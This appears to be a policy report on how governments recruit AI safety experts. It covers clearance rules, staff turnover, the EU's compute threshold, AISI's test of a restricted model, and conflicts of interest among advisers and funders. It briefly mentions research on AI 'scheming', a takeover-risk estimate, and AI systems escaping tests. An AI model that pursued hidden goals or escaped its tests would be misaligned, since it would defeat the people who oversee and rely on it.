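AISI can offer technical jobs to people of almost any nationality, but security clearance rules limit whom it can hire. The security engineer in the July advertisement needs Security Check clearance and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. AISI's careers page gives two years as the usual minimum. For a post on chemical and biological risks, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* specifies Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual levels, and states that it is "largely restricted to UK nationals".

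These rules are sensible, since a team that tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may see material that could help a terrorist. But they leave the fewest candidates for work on some of the most dangerous subjects. Wallich points out that experts who haven't lived in the UK for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings. A department can sometimes split the job, so that a foreign researcher designs the general method for testing a model and a cleared colleague applies it to the secret material. This takes two people instead of one, and the cleared colleague has to know the science well enough to notice when the method doesn't fit.

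A government can also open an office where the specialists already live. In May 2024 AISI announced one in San Francisco, to be close to the American institute and to recruit people on both sides of the Atlantic. Staff there would be near the AI companies but far from the ministers they advise.

### Loans and short stays

Secondments give a government senior people it couldn't otherwise attract, for little or no money, but only for a while. The Taskforce's part-time professors and Reich's nine months in Washington are examples. In 2024 the British and Canadian institutes agreed to create secondment routes so that each could use the other's specialists. These loans don't increase either country's total supply of specialists, but they may fill a gap at a critical time.

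Direct hires often treat government as a temporary job too. Some of AISI's staff call it a "tour of duty", and the advertisement on Tech Nation asks only that recruits be available for at least 24 months. To stay the same size, a team of 100 must replace 50 people a year if members stay for two years on average, or 25 if they stay for four. With two-year stays, the typical employee has been there for only about a year, so few people will remember why the team dropped a test or what a company promised in an earlier negotiation.

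A researcher who would refuse a career in government may agree to a fixed term of two years, and she arrives knowing what the companies can do now. But if she plans to go back to a company, she may hesitate to be strict with a future employer. It would make sense to use fixed terms for people who test current models, and to keep posts that depend on institutional memory, such as those dealing with companies or other governments, for people who intend to stay.

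People also leave over promotion, and Wallich says rigid structures frustrate staff. AISI's pay scale could have this effect, because someone hired at the top of level 6 can get only one more rise, of £10,000, before she has to become a senior leader or move. A department could let strong researchers advance without managing people, which would cost little at AISI's size.

Staff may also leave because they can't speak freely. The column in Mint reports that AISI staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new systems only in private. Public servants who see company secrets have to accept some limits on what they can say, but the institute can soften those limits by publishing as much of its research as possible.

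### Whether governments are worse at hiring than anyone else

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said of AI regulation that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark in his first report and set out to disprove it. Three years later AISI has about 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American institute had almost no money when it recruited Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field.

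One can therefore reasonably argue that these governments have hired well, and that the difficulty is the shortage of specialists, which affects every employer. Hogarth called them "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", and companies have trouble keeping them too. OpenAI reportedly lost nearly half its safety researchers in 2024.

The evidence for this view is strongest in the UK, where the government gave AISI a large budget and unusual freedom over pay. Even there, the headcount shows that AISI could recruit, but not how many of the recruits were experienced. A less favoured team in the same department had more trouble. Clark (2024) told Parliament in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* that this team, which builds AI tools for public services, had filled 43 of its 70 posts. It was new and still recruiting, so the gap may since have closed.

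Some obstacles affect governments more than they affect most other employers. AI companies seldom require ten years' residence in the country, and they can raise a researcher's salary without disrupting pay across a whole civil service. A government can change most of these rules itself, as the UK has done for AISI's pay, but no single employer can quickly increase the number of people with ten years' experience.

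In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and suggested METR for the job. The columnist in Mint preferred AISI, because it has no commercial conflicts of interest and a government body would offer a clearer route from testing to enforcement. METR had about 31 technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list and would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, so governments' difficulty in hiring is not a strong reason to leave the work to private organisations.

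## What a shortage of senior experts does to policy

Governments have few senior AI safety specialists to call on. This shortage may make their policy worse, but that needs testing, because governments also write bad rules for reasons unrelated to their advisers.

### How the harm could arise

Mistakes may survive because few people can spot them. Suppose a department declares a model safe because it failed a test of hacking skill, but the testers had given it too little time to finish. An experienced tester would ask about the time limit, but if the department's only experienced tester designed the test, nobody will ask. An official can check the review by asking who outside the team read the work and had the authority to reject it. The review is too weak if nobody can give a name, or if strangers keep sending corrections after publication.

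A mistake in a law can go unfixed even after experts find it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the risk categories of the EU's draft AI Act and could not place nearly 40% of them. Three years later, Gardhouse and colleagues still find it unclear whether an AI agent that trains a company's own staff counts as high-risk.

Advisers who can't check a company's claims may end up repeating them. AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models, according to The Indian Express. Advisers may be repeating a company's claims if a briefing's figures come mostly from the company the decision concerns, or if their office has never asked a company a hard question about its report.

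A technically strong adviser may also misjudge what an agency can do. Such a misjudgement, whoever makes it, can delay a policy, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers set a date for the rules to apply but left the technical standards to a European body whose members come largely from industry. The standards were late, and Gardhouse and colleagues call this a key factor in the EU's decision to postpone the rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A rule with a start date but no staff or budget for its first year is a warning sign, as is a start date that keeps moving.

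When only one expert knows something, the department loses that knowledge when the expert leaves. It can check for this risk with little effort by having a colleague use the files to give the expert's next briefing while the expert is on holiday. If the colleague has to ask an AI company what it agreed to last year, the files aren't good enough.

Urgent work can also leave too little time for checking. In late 2025 the EU AI Office had 125 staff across six units, against a target of 140, and slow recruitment had left posts empty, including some in its leadership. An office in that position will put work with deadlines first. An official would see the effect in overdue reviews, or in company reports that staff have filed but not read.

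All of these signs can have other causes. A date may slip because ministers changed their minds, and a post may be empty because the pay is too low. To tell whether seniority is the problem, an official can ask whether a capable recruit with two years' experience would have prevented the failure. If so, the office needs more people and doesn't have to wait for senior ones.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

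The AI Act's training compute figure of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is a good test case because its origins and its critics are on record. Training compute is the total number of calculations that computers perform while a model learns. Each floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. Multiplying the computers' speed by the time they run gives an estimate of the total. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take 29 days to reach 10^25.

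The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. If a developer uses more than that to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer takes on the extra duties for models with systemic risk. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also covered cloud companies that host clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

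In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* had already offered 10^26 as an example of "one simple approach" to deciding which models might be dangerous. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written soon after the EU reached a deal on the Act that December, credits the wider idea of regulating models by compute to the "Center for AI Governance", probably the Centre for the Governance of AI.

EU negotiators took up the compute threshold late in their talks. They considered values from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, and settled on 10^25. They had little time to study the choice. Agence Europe reports that they provisionally resolved the rules for AI models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. They were also trying to settle a larger dispute, in which the Spanish presidency wanted stricter rules for high-impact models while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct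 instead of rules.

The researchers who proposed a compute limit knew it was crude. They argued that models trained with more compute are more likely to have dangerous abilities, but warned that models below any fixed limit would also become more likely to have them over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU's limit. The July paper described an alternative, exempting any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be harmless. But that requires reliable tests and people to run them, and no government had a testing institute until that November.

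Two days after the final agreement, Hacker (2023), a law professor, argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that the 10^25 threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and the Claude and Bard models of the time, and cited a study that put compliance costs for models of that size at roughly 1% of their development costs.

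Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that she had raised some relevant problems but misunderstood what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators then use other evidence to decide what to do about those models.

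By 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision.

Hacker could be right that the threshold is too high and the two governments right that it is too low, because it serves two purposes and moving it helps one while hurting the other. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold meant to identify those models has to rise as companies spend more on training. But a model's ability to help someone make a weapon stays just as dangerous when better models exist, and reaching that ability takes less compute each year, so a threshold meant to catch it has to fall.

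The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations has become less suitable because it could soon cover more models than regulators can handle, and it misses some worrying ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26, which could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code of practice proposed 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. That would still be fewer than one person per model, although a company's successive models probably share much of their paperwork. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with only 10^24 operations, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU could still regulate it as a systemic risk.

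Developers have also found ways to get more ability out of a model after training, for example by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute for each answer. Neither the EU threshold nor the American one counts that extra compute. Regulators also can't check the training figure independently, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so they depend on what the developer reports.

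Lawmakers prepared for some of this by making 10^25 only a presumption, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, developers can contest a designation, and the Commission can change the number without a new law, though it has been slow to do so. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The American threshold no longer applies, because in January 2025 President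 Trump revoked the order that set it.

It is hard to blame any of this on a lack of senior people in 2023. The researchers who proposed the idea described its main weakness themselves, and critics described others within days. Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager, who both had long careers in other fields, helped write the July paper, as did Hooker. A more experienced group might still have chosen a compute limit, because the alternatives were worse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that lawmakers rely on such limits mainly because they offer an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

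A shortage of experts may have done more harm afterwards. A crude number can work if someone keeps it up to date, which requires following the research, deciding which small models to designate, and defending the change to governments that want something else. An office with few people who can do this will tend to leave the number unchanged. But the Commission's delay is only weak evidence of a shortage, because it also had a political reason to wait. France and Germany wanted a change that would have favoured their own companies.

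### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI offers evidence on the other side. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI, then less than two and a half years old, was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express.

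The test was useful because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. AISI, which had nothing to sell, gave ministers, banks and hospitals a second opinion. It could do this partly because it was already doing similar work. Around that time, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which usually takes a skilled human 20 hours. A team with such a test ready can run a new model through it in days, and most of the people running it don't need many years of experience.

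However, AISI is a young organisation with several experienced people, such as Geoffrey Irving and Adam Beaumont. Six days is only the time between two announcements, so AISI may have had the model for longer. Anthropic also chose to give it access. The case therefore shows that a few senior people with a larger, younger team can do high-quality technical work quickly, provided a company cooperates.

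AISI's speed at testing is little evidence that the same team would give good advice on what to do next. After a test, a minister might have to decide whether to warn hospitals, ask a company to delay a release or propose a law, none of which AISI has the power to impose.

### What studies of legislatures show

Political scientists have studied what happens when lawmakers have too little expert help, mostly in the United States. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used two datasets of bills that a pro-business group, the American Legislative Exchange Council, had drafted for state lawmakers to copy. He found that lawmakers were more likely to rely on these bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. This supports the worry about dependence on companies, because a lawmaker with no one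 to draft a bill on AI may get one from somebody with an interest in the result.

Experience also seems to help. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) found that members of Congress with more experienced legislative staff tended to score higher on a measure of how far their bills progressed. But some of this link may exist because good lawmakers attract experienced staff and keep them for longer. The score also doesn't measure whether the bills would work.

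These studies apply only partly to AI advice, because they measure legislative experience, which is closer to the hypothetical civil servant's twenty years in government than to a researcher's five years in AI safety. They suggest that a ministry will get more done with people who know how laws pass, and will depend less on outsiders if it has enough staff. They don't show how many years an adviser should have spent studying AI.

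### Whether longer experience improves judgement

Research on forecasting suggests that length of service is a poor way to judge advisers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Years of experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. Their reasoning mattered more, and those who drew on many ideas and readily admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one theory.

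Experience should improve advice about testing AI more than advice about its future. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people develop reliable intuition when their work follows regular patterns and gives them prompt, clear feedback. A researcher who attacks a chatbot's safeguards learns the same day whether the attack worked, and after a few hundred attempts probably has a good sense of what to try next. Someone who advises on whether to pass a law may wait years for the result, and even then can't see what would have happened without it.

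In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large panel of experts, found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A government that relied on such a panel might prepare too late. But the finding doesn't compare veterans with newcomers. It also concerns how fast models improve at set tasks, and an expert who gets that wrong may still be right about which safeguards fail.

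Departments can use this research without settling the question. They could ask every adviser for a few forecasts a year with dates and probabilities, such as the chance that an open-weight model will complete AISI's 32-step attack by next June. After two or three years they would have a record of each adviser's judgement that doesn't depend on age or reputation. The forecasts would test only part of an adviser's work, but few departments have even that information about their advisers.

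### The case that political will is the bottleneck

More senior advisers will not improve policy if ministers ignore good advice. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that most of the problem is this lack of political will. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, wrote the post and tells readers to discount its argument for that reason.

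The argument begins with measures that experts already recommend but companies and governments haven't adopted. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. Governments could also require firms that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. The White House's AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but it still isn't compulsory. People can see that these measures are possible without a new idea or an adviser with twenty years' experience.

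The author believes governments don't act because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The author sorts policymakers into stages: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, being engaged, and pushing for safety even when it harms their own interests. By the author's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed very advanced AI or loss of control, and about three have reached the last stage.

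The post attributes this partly to how the field spends its time. It cites a count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Companies are much better represented in meetings with officials. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Some specialists also avoid naming the risks they worry about most. The post describes a joint submission from around ten organisations that named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading.

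Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps making roughly its present effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. He has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. These are one researcher's guesses, but they explain why some people would have the next recruit work on persuasion rather than research.

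In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also supported slowing down. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) found almost no substantive response in Washington. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, President Trump answered, "No, I don't have any." *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable. The president had heard the warning and rejected it, so another expert with the same message would probably not have changed his mind.

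Voters were closer to the experts than to the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Better expert advice might improve such a bill but wouldn't secure those Republican votes.

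In *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) blames American lawmakers' failures on the power of the AI industry and a decades-long effort to weaken the institutions that could regulate it. She directly rejects the idea that the cause is a lack of technical expertise. Her example is Colorado, whose AI law lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination after more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked against it. Colorado's lawmakers had already passed those protections, so they can't have lacked the knowledge to write them.

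The case has weaknesses. The forum post's author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue and found that only one used the word "takeover", but an organisation can describe people losing control of AI without that word. The author also admits that some policymakers have heard the arguments about this risk and weren't persuaded. The Commission's 84 meetings with industry may show that advocates failed to get access to officials, or that officials needed facts that only companies had.

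Europe is harder to reconcile with this view. Its lawmakers had enough will to pass the AI Act over the objections of large companies and several governments, and the law lets the AI Office demand information and impose fines. Yet the independent experts who wrote the code of practice doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce it. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI, and found no clear plan for the computing power the office would need to test frontier models. Political will can also fail during enforcement, as the forum post argues, citing the weak enforcement of an earlier EU law on social media. But even a strict office would need staff who could identify what was wrong with a company's tests.

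According to the forum post, a policymaker is often persuaded after hearing the same point from several respected people independently. If only a few people in the field have that standing, the shortage of senior experts is one reason for the lack of political will. To find out whether a particular failure came from a lack of expertise or a lack of will, an official can look for a workable written proposal that someone with authority turned down. If one exists, the obstacle was probably political. If nobody had managed to write one, or nobody could tell whether it would work, the department needed better advice.

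### A study that could test the link

The studies of legislatures and forecasters bear only indirectly on whether experienced advisers produce better AI policy. A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write a realistic draft rule, such as one requiring companies to report when an AI system escapes a test, and plant twelve mistakes in it. Four might be technical, such as a definition that excludes most real escapes. Four might come from ignoring past results, such as requiring a safeguard that has already failed. The last four might give an agency duties it has no power to carry out.

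The researchers would then recruit 80 reviewers: 20 with less than two years in AI safety, 20 with two to five, 20 with more than five, and 20 civil servants with no experience in the field. Each would have a day to review the draft alone, and judges who didn't know the reviewer's background would count the mistakes found and the false alarms. If the most experienced group found many more of the mistakes about past results but no more of the technical ones, departments could save their few senior people for questions that depend on the field's history. If that group did no better on any kind of mistake, departments would have little reason to choose reviewers for their long experience in AI safety. Some reviewers should also work in pairs, because a newcomer and a civil servant together might find more than one senior expert alone.

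This kind of experiment can't show whether ministers listen. To study that, researchers could follow offices that applied for a technical fellow. Some don't get one, often because a programme has more willing hosts than fellows. If programmes assigned some fellows by lottery among equally suitable hosts, researchers could compare the offices two years later on how many of their proposals survived outside review, how many an agency could enforce, and how much of the text came from companies. Horizon's largest cohort has only 35 fellows, so it would take several years of lotteries to detect anything but a large effect.

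## Getting sound advice from a small and closely connected pool

A minister who asks for a second opinion on AI safety may well get it from a friend or former colleague of the first adviser. Perhaps 200 to 400 people in the world have five years' experience in the field, and some hold several posts at once. The same person may advise a government, help direct a research fund and run an organisation that depends on grants. Holding several posts isn't improper, but these overlaps and personal ties make it hard for the minister to know how many separate judgements they have heard, or what each adviser stands to gain. Other small scientific fields have the same difficulty.

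### Yoshua Bengio's roles

The best-documented case is that of Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report for the British government. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would pay Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, £720,000 to help produce the second edition, without inviting other bids. The money was for specialists to write the report, as well as designers, proofreaders and similar staff.

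The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave the government's reasons in the notice, *International Resource* (2025). A minister had appointed Bengio directly, and as chair he would settle the report's scope and choose its writers and senior advisers. The department considered it essential that these people answer to him, and argued that this required a contract with his own institute, Mila. It also said Mila could find the right experts because it was a world leader in AI safety research and had the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers.

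The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology confirmed the award on 19 May. Mila had an earlier £200,000 contract for the first edition and its interim version. The notice for that contract, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), states that only Mila could supply the services, for technical reasons.

The argument about accountability is reasonable, because a chair who can't direct the writers can't answer for the report. But it means that the minister who picked the chair in effect picked the supplier too. Another university could perhaps have employed the writers under a contract that put Bengio in charge, though this would have taken time to arrange. The argument about Mila's expertise is weaker, since a competition would have shown whether anyone else could recruit the same people.

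The April notice records that officials had assessed conflicts of interest, but not what they found. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's posts, describes two later exchanges in the House of Lords. When asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that officials had carried out an assessment.

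The other exchange was about the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI puts the fund at over £27 million and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its backers, along with several governments and charities. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, one of which he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. A question in October covered the board's part in funding decisions, the interests its members had declared, when they had to step aside, and how much LawZero had received.

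The government answered that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the question about declared interests and stepping aside.

This deals with the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped to choose his own project. A smaller worry is that the board guides the direction of the research, so an adviser could benefit his own organisation by helping to decide which topics matter, without seeing any applications. AISI published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand. Kahl could not establish whether officials had done so.

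In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is more than 200 times the British grant. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* explains that LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI to monitor other AI agents. If Bengio advised a government to invest in such monitors, he might well be right, but LawZero could also benefit.

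None of this shows that Bengio gave bad advice, and Kahl addresses his questions to the institutions. He argues that each institution examines only its own decision. Procurement officials can properly review a contract, and grant assessors a proposal, without anyone considering how the two fit together. A British department can't supervise appointments in Canada or at the UN, but it can ask an adviser to list every current post, grant and pending application, and make one named official responsible for reading the whole list.

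### The people who hand out the money

Grantmakers fund much of the research that advisers cite. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a survey of the field's hiring needs, cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. The estimate is from Julian Hazell of the Astralis Foundation, a former AI safety grantmaker. These grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average.

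Zurek estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, likely supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. This is an informed guess from someone who had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on what Coefficient's grantmakers had written. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

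An organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder has a reason not to attack that funder's priorities in public. A funder's choices can also have a less visible effect on which experts a minister hears from. According to Zurek, Coefficient does not support some whole categories of projects, and promising projects in those categories may struggle to find money elsewhere. If nobody pays for a line of research, few people become expert in it.

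Grantmakers are often junior. Hazell's post at Coefficient was his first full-time job in AI safety after graduate school. A grantmaker told Zurek that the field usually loses too much when a senior specialist leaves other work for grantmaking, and that it is often better to hire someone young and let them learn. This is a sensible response to the shortage, but it means someone in their first job may help decide what evidence reaches governments a few years later.

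Transformer points out that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most AI safety non-profits rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. If those donors withdrew, many groups would have to close or turn to AI companies for money, and ministers would then hear from fewer people who could criticise an AI company without risking their funding.

Personal ties often accompany the financial ones. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano now leads safety work at CAISI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. METR has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that people in the field handled such ties in good faith. Even so, a minister who gets the same advice from METR, CAISI and a group funded by Coefficient should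 not assume that the three reached it independently.

### The dispute over congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Fellowship, some of whose fellows worked in Congress. Critics said the fellows were part of a network that drew policymakers' attention to extinction risk and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared the strict licensing some in the network favoured would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

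Horizon defended itself by saying that it promotes no policy agenda and that its fellows work for the offices that host them. An office can also turn a fellow down. But a funder can have an effect without giving instructions, because a programme that mostly attracts people who worry about losing control of AI will send Congress people with that worry.

Without a fellow, many offices would have had no specialist at all. Hertel-Fernandez found that lawmakers who are short of help rely more on interest groups, so a fellow whose salary comes from a known source may be an improvement, provided the office tells people who pays. An office can also have the fellow's memos on contested bills read by someone from a different programme, or ask the fellow to write the best case against their own recommendation.

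### Publishing without peer review

In a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to explain how the AI safety field forms its views. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their account, these channels both recruit people and produce the field's knowledge, so newcomers learn what to believe from the community that will later hire them. The study doesn't test whether the field's claims are wrong, and a community can also pass on correct ideas in this way.

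Some researchers think these close connections have already led to mistakes. A paper quoted by Transformer compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. It warns that a small set of overlapping authors, already worried about advanced AI, may do the same with models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed it partly on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to that research reinvent existing methods.

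Peer review might catch some of this, but much of the field's work appears first on forums or as preprints. In a 2023 forum post, David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study in which none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Because the study covered only ten papers and one person classified them, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

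The main argument for publishing without formal review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, during which the leading models may change a great deal. Formal review in computer science is also often poor, because reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to a chatbot. Researchers throughout machine learning rely on preprints for similar reasons, and a good forum discussion can expose a mistake within hours.

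This defence is strong for a test of a new model, since a warning that arrives three months late may be useless. It is much weaker for legislation. The EU took years to write the AI Act, so outsiders had time to check any study used in drafting it. The defence also doesn't explain why reviewers should come from the same circle, since a department can pay someone from another field to read a paper in a week.

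### Why ten advisers may be worth two

Asking several people helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose ten advisers each estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail. Some will guess too high and others too low, so the average should be closer to the truth than a typical single guess. But if they all learned from the same papers and worked with the same people, they may all guess too high.

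Correlation measures how far two advisers' errors move together. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's error, which is the average of its square if the adviser has no constant bias. For n equally accurate advisers with a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

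If m advisers were fully independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would do as well as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the result for other values.

| Correlation between errors | Ten advisers are worth | A hundred advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|
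| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of advisers would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones. Adding ten people from the same circle to the first ten raises the equivalent number from 1.8 to 1.9, but adding one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors raises it to 2.8. To get the full benefit, the department has to give the outsider about a third of the weight instead of one vote in eleven. If the outsider's errors had twice the variance because she knew less about AI, the equivalent number would still be 2.3.

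Nobody knows how correlated AI safety advisers' errors are, and the correlation surely differs by subject. It is probably lower for attacks on chatbots, where advisers get quick results that correct their mistakes, than for forecasts, where many researchers made the same mistake about AlphaGo. A department could estimate the correlation after a few years by collecting dated forecasts from its advisers and comparing their errors.

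Advisers who agree may share the same error, but ten independent people would also agree if the evidence were clear, as it would be on whether a model had completed a hacking test. To find out whether its advisers reached their views independently, a department can ask each of them what first persuaded them. If eight of the ten name the same paper, the department should have someone outside the group check it.

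### How three expert panels choose members and handle disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, the EU's scientific panel and the UN's scientific panel on AI all try to give governments a broader view than one adviser could. They choose their members in different ways:

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The chair picks the writers and senior advisers | The European Commission, after an open call | The Secretary-General proposes names after an open call; the General Assembly appoints |
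| Size | About 100 experts | Up to 60 | 40 |
| Conflicts of interest | Officials assessed them for the Mila contract and kept the result private | Members' declarations are public | Reviewed before nomination; no individual declarations in the first report |
| Disagreement | The text describes where researchers differ | The Commission's rules set the procedure | The first report gives a broad consensus and says no member endorses all of it |

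The International AI Safety Report depends most on one person, but it also draws on an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that 100 experts from 30 countries guided the second edition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The 220-page edition makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This makes agreement easier, because people who want opposite laws can accept the same summary of the evidence, but it means the minister has to get advice on what to do from someone else.

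The EU panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk. The AI Act requires members to be independent of AI developers and to publish their declarations of interest. These are the clearest rules of the three, and they suit a panel whose alert could lead to action against a company.

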